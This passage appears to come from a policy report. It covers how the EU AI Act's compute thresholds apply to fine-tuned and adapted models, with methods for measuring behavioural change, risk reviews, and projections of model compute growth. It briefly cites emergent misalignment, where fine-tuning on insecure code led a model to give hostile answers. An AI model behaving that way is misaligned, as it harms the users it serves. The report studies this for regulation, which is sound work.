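For a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.949. Training on another 5 trillion tokens, the amount in the one-third criterion, would reduce the loss by about 0.3%, to 1.942. The formula comes from much smaller runs, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the improvement would clearly be slight.

How much fine-tuning changes a model depends on how far the new data differ from the data it has already seen, and compute does not measure that difference. Few companies would pay for 5 trillion tokens of similar data. An outside developer would more likely train the model on a new language or on code, which could change it a great deal in that area and little elsewhere.

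Repeating the same data also adds compute, but the business fine-tunes that O'Neill and colleagues studied stopped improving after about two passes. Even Cursor's Composer models leave unclear how much heavy adaptation changes general ability, because Cursor has published few results outside coding.

### Measuring the change directly

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the original and modified models and comparing the results. Their preferred method gives each model a capability profile, which records how difficult a task it can manage in each of four broad cognitive domains. The distance between two profiles is the sum of the absolute differences:

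d = |o₁ − m₁| + |o₂ − m₂| + |o₃ − m₃| + |o₄ − m₄|

Here o is the original model's level in each domain and m is the modified model's. If a fine-tune raises one level by 1.5 and lowers another by 0.5, the distance is 2. The modified model would count as new if the distance exceeded a threshold, which the study leaves to policymakers.

They considered using only the largest single difference but preferred the sum because it adds up over successive modifications, as long as they affect different domains or push in the same direction. This would help with repeated modifications, which the Commission's guidelines don't cover. If a later modification undoes an earlier one, the distance from the original returns to zero, while the compute total keeps rising.

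The formula counts lost abilities the same as gained ones. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that removing skills from a model is much easier than adding them. A small company that damaged a model's mathematical ability while fine-tuning it to process invoices could therefore become the provider of a "new" model that was less capable than the old one. Separate thresholds for gains and losses would avoid this problem.

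Their second method compares the models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions. It uses a measure called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance:

CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose both models answer 80% of the questions correctly, and each question has four options. Two unrelated models with these scores would both be right 64% of the time and would choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance on 65.3% of the questions. If the models agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is 0.71. If they agree on only 70%, it is 0.13, which suggests that they are almost unrelated despite their identical scores. The full version of CAPA uses the probability a model assigns to each option, which makes it more sensitive.

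Comparing a model's individual answers and comparing its capability profile can give different results. A fine-tune might change many answers without changing the profile, or leave most answers alone while the model begins to solve problems one level harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues favour profiles because GPAI models are defined by their breadth, and comparing individual answers across that breadth would take a huge number of benchmarks.

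Capability profiles would probably detect the effect of the s1 fine-tune but miss that of the fine-tune on insecure code, which mainly changed what the model was inclined to do. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's propensities, and hence its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same. They suggest adding propensities to the profile but leave the details to future work. CAPA could detect a change in propensities only if someone had included the right questions.

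A sample report in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) describes a fine-tuned model that recommended urgent care in 10.8% of cases, compared with 29.0% before fine-tuning. A general test of medical knowledge might not reveal this change, so test questions may have to be quite specific.

Testing would take little compute. Running 10,000 questions of 1,000 tokens each through the original and modified versions of an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 3 × 10^17 FLOP. That is as much as a typical small LoRA job, but one chip can do it in an hour or two. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) similarly estimates that a full audit takes minutes to hours of compute for fine-tunes like those it studied, and concludes that access to the model is the bigger obstacle. Someone who fine-tunes an open-weight model has access to both versions, but a customer who fine-tunes through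 an API may not be able to see the probabilities that CAPA needs.

Pacchiardi and colleagues describe direct testing as moderately burdensome. Staff time would probably cost a small developer more than chips. A company that retrains its model every week would also have to repeat the tests, because results for one version do not apply to the next.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) raises a more basic objection to two proposals for judging modifications by the intervention or the resulting behaviour, which is that they don't first define the model said to have changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that there is no objectively correct point at which an altered model becomes a distinct one. Better measurement would therefore not remove the need for a legal decision about where that point lies.

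### Testing whether compute predicts change

The Joint Research Centre study also considers keeping a simple proxy, if experiments show that it works. Possible proxies include compute, cost, the amount and variety of data, and the strength of the alteration, each measured in absolute terms or relative to the original model. Compute does not work as a proxy for every method, because quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, can change a model's behaviour without any training.

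The study proposes testing one fine-tuning method at a time, such as supervised fine-tuning with LoRA. Researchers would apply the method to several models, systematically vary the compute and data, and measure how much each model's capability profile changed. If one proxy or a combination of them predicted the change well enough, regulators could convert a behavioural threshold into a number that companies can calculate in advance. The study suggests starting with the most popular methods, since nobody could test them all.

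This would keep the main advantage of the present rule, and a small developer would pay almost nothing because regulators or researchers would do the experiments. But the study reports no results from the procedure, so it doesn't support one third over any other fraction. The s1 results suggest that compute alone would predict poorly, since the models from two runs of about the same size solved 11 and 15 problems. A proxy that included the type of data might predict better but would be more complicated.

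### Adding an assessment of risk

The law already leaves some room to look beyond compute, because the one-third criterion is only an indication of significant change. Lawyers writing for Technology's Legal Edge interpret the European Commission's guidelines as calling for a case-by-case assessment (*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose a way to make that assessment. Citing emergent misalignment, they argue that fine-tuning on a small dataset is not automatically minor, but they think requiring full testing after every fine-tune would be too onerous. Under their test, a modifier becomes a provider if it exceeds the one-third threshold or if a structured review, which they call consequence scanning, finds a major new or increased risk. The review draws on failure mode and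 effects analysis, an engineering method that ranks possible failures by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

Under their test, fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally not make a company a provider. Fine-tuning on news reports about crimes could, because the model might falsely accuse a real person. A company that did this would have only the ordinary GPAI duties unless the new risk was systemic. If someone fine-tuned a systemic-risk model on hate speech, the heavier duties could apply.

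The test also covers changes that involve no training. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would not count, but connecting it to a nuclear regulator's documents might. If a maintenance assistant endangered workers because its manuals were out of date, Hacker and Holweg would leave the matter to liability law, because the fault is in the database, not the model.

The review would catch risks that an informed person could predict from the data or the intended use. It would probably flag the insecure-code dataset, although few people would have predicted that training on it would lead to hostile answers about unrelated subjects. The review would be less useful when harmless-looking data has an unexpected effect. Finding such effects requires testing the finished model, which brings back much of the cost that Hacker and Holweg wanted to avoid.

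A review of this kind might take a small developer a few days of work, and Hacker and Holweg suggest simplified compliance for small companies. A positive finding would be more expensive. Hacker and Holweg argue that anyone who becomes a provider by modifying a model should also count as a manufacturer under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states have until December 2026 to write into national law. The company could then be liable for injuries or property damage caused by a defect in the part it changed.

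The test is also much less predictable than a numerical threshold. News reports are common training data, so many small fine-tuners could become providers, depending on what counts as a "major" risk. A company that reviewed its model carefully might take on duties that a competitor avoided by not checking.

Hacker and Holweg borrow the idea of substantial modification from the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose project had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, points to a legal difficulty with this in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). High-risk systems are assessed for a defined purpose before release, which gives regulators a baseline for judging later changes, but general-purpose systems usually have no such baseline. This is less of a problem for a fine-tuner who can test the original model alongside the new one.

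Hacker and Holweg approve of one compute rule that the Commission later dropped. Under the April 2025 draft, a modifier would have had systemic-risk duties if its compute and the base model's together exceeded 10^25 FLOP, provided that it knew or should have known how much compute the base model had used. This would have stopped companies from avoiding the threshold by dividing development among themselves. It would also have covered a small modification that takes a model past 10^25 FLOP. The rule's absence from the final guidelines somewhat strengthens the argument that nobody has systemic-risk duties in that case.

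### Designation below the threshold

The Commission can also designate models below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, so it need not rely on compute alone. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the AI Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Act's criteria for designation include benchmark results, the size and quality of the training data, the types of input and output, and the number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market if it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

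*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues for using this power on ESM3, a model for designing proteins. ESM3 took about 10^24 FLOP to train, a tenth of the threshold, but it was among the most advanced models in its field. The argument depends on ESM3 being a GPAI model. The Commission's guidelines exclude models of weather or physical systems from that category even at 10^24 FLOP, and ESM3's developer could argue that a protein model is similar.

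The Commission could designate a model that became highly capable through fine-tuning with little compute, or one that many people use. Most small developers would have nothing to do because the Commission would do the initial work. The developer of a designated model would have the full systemic-risk duties as soon as the Commission informed it, and could ask for a reassessment only after six months and with new reasons.

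The Commission would have to find each model and build a case against it, which would be too slow to keep up when anyone can publish a fine-tune within hours. Developers would also find it hard to predict which models the Commission would choose.

Designation also does not by itself make a fine-tuner a provider, and only providers have systemic-risk duties. If the fine-tune used little compute, the Commission would first have to show that the fine-tune had significantly changed the model. That would require the kind of evidence about behaviour that the one-third criterion was meant to make unnecessary.

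## Will more adaptations cross the thresholds?

More adaptations will probably cross the EU's one-third criterion, but mostly at companies that can spend tens of millions of dollars. Larger RL budgets and cheaper computing make the criterion easier to reach, while growth in open base models makes it harder, because larger models generally take more compute to train. If base models keep growing at their recent pace, a company with a fixed budget will fall further short of the criterion every year.

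### How fast base models are growing

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 publicly disclosed models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that may have reached that level. It searched the releases of leading AI companies, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded large models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. When a developer had not disclosed enough to calculate the compute, Epoch AI usually estimated it from benchmark scores. It estimated that two models exceeded 10^26 FLOP, Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (1.5 × 10^26).

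Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will pass 10^26 FLOP. It first projects each year's largest training run from investment, chip performance per dollar and run length. It then spreads the year's other models below that maximum, roughly following the pattern since 2010. The median projection, from May 2025, was 10 models by 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. The 2030 figure fell to 61 if investment levelled off and rose to 528 if it boomed.

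Neither count includes adaptations as separate models. Epoch AI treats a base model and its post-trained versions as one model, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count once, and fine-tunes of Llama 3.1 405B add nothing to the total. The number of models legally above a threshold could be much larger under a cumulative rule.

Open models matter most for fine-tuners. Among recent open-weight models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from April 2026, has the highest estimated training compute, at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, and several others took between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 in late 2024, so the compute used to train DeepSeek's base models grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The trend is less clear for open models in general, because Llama 3.1 405B used about four times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and came out almost two years earlier.

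This growth has opposite effects under the two kinds of rule. In the EU, an outside developer can now do three times as much training on DeepSeek's base model before becoming a provider, because a third of the base compute rose from 1.1 × 10^24 to 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP. Under a cumulative rule, a larger base leaves less room for fine-tuning below the threshold. If the compute used for DeepSeek's models keeps growing 2.2 times a year, one will reach 10^26 FLOP in early 2029. At 4.6 times a year, Epoch AI's median assumption for the largest training runs, one would reach it in late 2027. Even a tiny fine-tune of that model might make a company a frontier developer in California, depending on how the state resolves the ambiguity in SB 53.

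### Growing RL budgets

Post-training used to take very little compute. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B took about 1% of the pretraining compute. For R1, the study cites an estimate that post-training took 20% of the total budget, although by DeepSeek's own chip-hour figures the project took 5.5% of the pretraining time. For V3.2, DeepSeek later spent more than 10% of the pretraining cost on post-training.

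If that share doubled every year, it would exceed one third within two years of V3.2. The share already accounts for the growth of the base model. But two figures from one company are too few to establish a trend, and they measure chip time and cost, which overstate RL's share of the FLOP.

Cursor's fine-tuning compute grew much faster. By the estimates above, the company added 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP for Composer 2 in March 2026 and 3.3 × 10^25 for Composer 2.5 in May. It then stopped adapting Kimi and trained its next model from scratch with SpaceXAI.

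Very large adaptations may remain rare, because a company that can afford one can almost afford to train its own base model. When an adaptation just meets the one-third criterion, the base model supplies 75% of the total compute, which is a large saving. For Composer 2.5, it supplied only 15%. Training a model from scratch with the same total compute would have taken about 18% more compute than Cursor spent, and Cursor could have chosen its own architecture and pretraining data.

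### When would $5 million be enough?

Suppose a company has $5 million for an adaptation and wants to know when that will buy more than a third of a leading open base model's compute. The calculation below starts in December 2026 and makes these assumptions:

- The base took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, like Kimi K2.5, so a third is 1.9 × 10^24.
- An H100 costs $2.95 an hour. The money buys 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP at 30% utilisation, or 6.0 × 10^23 at 10%, which is more realistic for RL.
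- A dollar buys 1.35 times as much compute each year, the rate that Erben and colleagues cite. Epoch AI's projection uses 1.3.
- The company spends the whole budget on the final training run.

If the base's compute grows by a factor b each year, the time in years is

t = ln(one third of the base ÷ compute the money buys today) / ln(1.35 / b)

This has a solution only if b is less than 1.35. Otherwise the base grows faster than the price of compute falls, and the company never catches up. The last column shows what a third of the base would cost in December 2030.

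| Yearly growth of the base's compute | $5 million is enough, at 30% utilisation | $5 million is enough, at 10% utilisation | Cost of a third in December 2030, at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Early 2027 | Late 2030 | $4.8 million |
| 1.2 times | Mid-2027 | 2036 | $10 million |
| 2.2 times (DeepSeek's recent rate) | Never | Never | $113 million |
| 4.6 times (Epoch AI's rate for the largest runs) | Never | Never | $2.2 billion |

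At DeepSeek's recent rate, then, adaptations of its newest base models would never cross the threshold. But companies don't have to use the newest base model. The first row also describes a company that keeps adapting a 2026 model. Such a company could cross the threshold in 2027 if it did mostly supervised training. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the base, the dates in that row move to 2028 and 2032. For a small base such as the 8-billion-parameter Apertus model, $5 million is already more than enough to cross the threshold.

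The price assumption may be optimistic. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for models released in 2024 and 2025. The price in November 2026 was near the top of that range. If compute got no cheaper and the base did not grow, $5 million would stay just short of the $5.3 million needed at 30% utilisation.

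The last assumption matters even more. Denain and Wu found that final training runs accounted for only 10% of spending on research and development compute at OpenAI, 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, another Chinese AI company. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. A fine-tuner probably needs fewer experiments than a company that trains from scratch. But if only $1 million of the $5 million went into the final run, the earliest date in the table would move from 2027 to 2032.

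Budgets can grow too. A company would have to increase its spending by about 63% a year to keep pace with a base that grows 2.2-fold a year. If it doubled its spending every year, an RL-heavy adaptation would cross the threshold in 2032, when the budget would be about $260 million.

### How repeated updates add up

A company can also reach a threshold gradually, through frequent updates like those that Cursor makes to Composer several times a day. No single update is likely to use much compute, so whether the company crosses the threshold depends on whether regulators add the updates together.

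A company might adapt Kimi K2.5 with three RL updates a day, each using 10^21 FLOP, enough to train on about 20,000 sessions of 200,000 tokens. Each update would use less than 0.02% of the base model's training compute, so none would reach the one-third threshold if updates were counted separately. Their combined compute would pass that threshold after 21 months, or after about nine weeks if each update were ten times as large.

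Whether a release crosses the one-third threshold also depends on which model it is compared with. Suppose a company releases five versions, each adding 30% to the compute of the one before. No release adds more than a third to the previous version's compute. But by the second release, the company has added 69% of the original model's compute, and the fifth version has 3.7 times the original's compute. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the criterion as a third of the "original model", which favours comparing each release with the model the company first downloaded.

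That reading doesn't settle what happens when the five releases come from five companies. Each could treat the version it downloaded as its original model, so none would become a provider under the criterion, even though together they had done most of the training. Regulators could add up one company's updates fairly easily, but adding up successive updates by unrelated companies would make the last company responsible for training it did not control.

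The rule is clearer once a company is a provider, because the European Commission then expects it to track the model's cumulative compute. It is still hard to decide when the provider should notify the Commission, since continuous training has no single large run to plan for. Erben and colleagues suggest notification when a provider commits to a training programme that it expects to pass the threshold within a set period. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP a day, DeepSeek could take V4-Pro from 9.7 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, and could work out the date in advance.

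### Should the EU raise its threshold to 10^26?

Erben and colleagues recommend raising the systemic-risk threshold to 10^26 FLOP. They think the AI Office should concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models because it has limited staff to evaluate them. They also think the present threshold catches older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their projections of the number of models above 10^25 FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which shows how hard it is to plan for a fixed threshold.

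Some governments and companies want the same change for economic reasons. In *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, Bertuzzi (2025) writes that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own firms, and that experts including Yoshua Bengio supported a revision together with a rebuttal mechanism. An industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, asked for a threshold of 10^26 before the duties began in August 2025.

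The main argument against raising the threshold is that developers keep getting more out of the same compute. Epoch AI cites estimates that this efficiency improves by a factor of 1.8 to 5.3 a year. At those rates, three years after lawmakers chose the threshold, developers could do with 10^25 FLOP what once took between 6 × 10^25 and 1.5 × 10^27. On that view, models just above the threshold are more dangerous now than such models were in 2023, and the EU should if anything lower it. After DeepSeek's success in early 2025, a Commission spokesperson told Pinsent Masons that many models were probably above the threshold, but that DeepSeek had reached frontier capabilities with less compute (*EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*).

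Which argument is better depends on the threshold's purpose. It should fall over time if it is meant to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability, but rise if it is meant to cover only the most advanced models. The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time, which supports raising the threshold. The Commission could still designate dangerous models below the threshold, but only one at a time.

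If the largest runs grow 4.6 times a year, a single tenfold increase in the threshold would make up for only 18 months of growth. Erben and colleagues suggest reviewing the threshold twice a year, or automatically keeping it at a tenth of the largest known run. With Grok-3 as the largest run, the threshold would be 4.6 × 10^25 FLOP. They warn that an automatic rule would make planning harder for developers and could tempt leading companies to time their disclosures to change the threshold.

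The Commission's priorities for 2026 included a review of the threshold, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that the Commission had not committed to a change, although observers expected tens of models to pass 10^25 in the following months.

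An increase would matter most to modifiers whose models total between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. The table shows their probable duties under the one-third criterion, assuming the Commission did not designate the models individually.

| Adaptation | Total (FLOP) | Modifier's duties with the line at 10^25 | Modifier's duties with the line at 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 2.3 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk provider | Ordinary GPAI provider |
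| Composer 2.5 | 3.9 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk provider | Ordinary GPAI provider |
| Llama 3.1 405B plus just over a third | 5.1 × 10^25 | Systemic-risk provider | Ordinary GPAI provider |
| Hermes 4, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | None | None |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro plus 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.0 × 10^25 | Disputed | None |

Cursor would keep the ordinary provider duties but would no longer have to evaluate Composer for dangerous capabilities or report serious incidents. A company that adapted Llama on the same scale and published the weights under a suitable licence could also use the open-source exemptions. The increase would not change who counts as a provider, because the threshold for that is one third of the base model's compute, which would stay the same.

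The exception is a base model whose compute nobody outside the company can estimate. If such a model lost its systemic-risk status, the fallback threshold for modifying it would drop from 3.3 × 10^24 to 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. So raising the main threshold would make some modifiers count as providers after a hundredth as much training compute, though with lighter duties. The Commission could avoid this by revising the lower fallback at the same time.

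If the threshold rose to 10^26 FLOP, the unsettled case of a small modification that takes a model over the threshold would affect base models between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. No recent open model has an estimate in that range. The change would also address a concern in *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act* that a company working on a base model just below 10^25 FLOP might avoid minor safety improvements to keep total compute down. The problem would return once open models grew large enough to reach the new range.

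### Compute spent on using a model

Companies can also improve a model's results without further training, by letting it reason for longer or by having it answer a question many times and choosing the best answer. Both methods use more compute each time someone uses the model, but this inference compute adds nothing to the training total.

Running a model can use a large amount of compute. Suppose a company runs an 8-billion-parameter model 100 times for each question, with 10,000 tokens per attempt. Each question takes 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP. At a million questions a day, the company would use a third of the smaller Apertus model's original training compute in 15 days, but none of this would count toward making it a provider. If it then trained the model on the best answers, the compute used to generate them could count, because generating them would be part of the training process.

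*Beyond Training* suggests, using illustrative figures, that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that uses more compute at inference. Erben and colleagues leave inference compute out of their proposed count because companies apply inference techniques downstream, while the threshold is aimed at model developers. A fine-tuner with a limited budget may get better results from longer reasoning than from more training, and this would improve its model without bringing it closer to any threshold.
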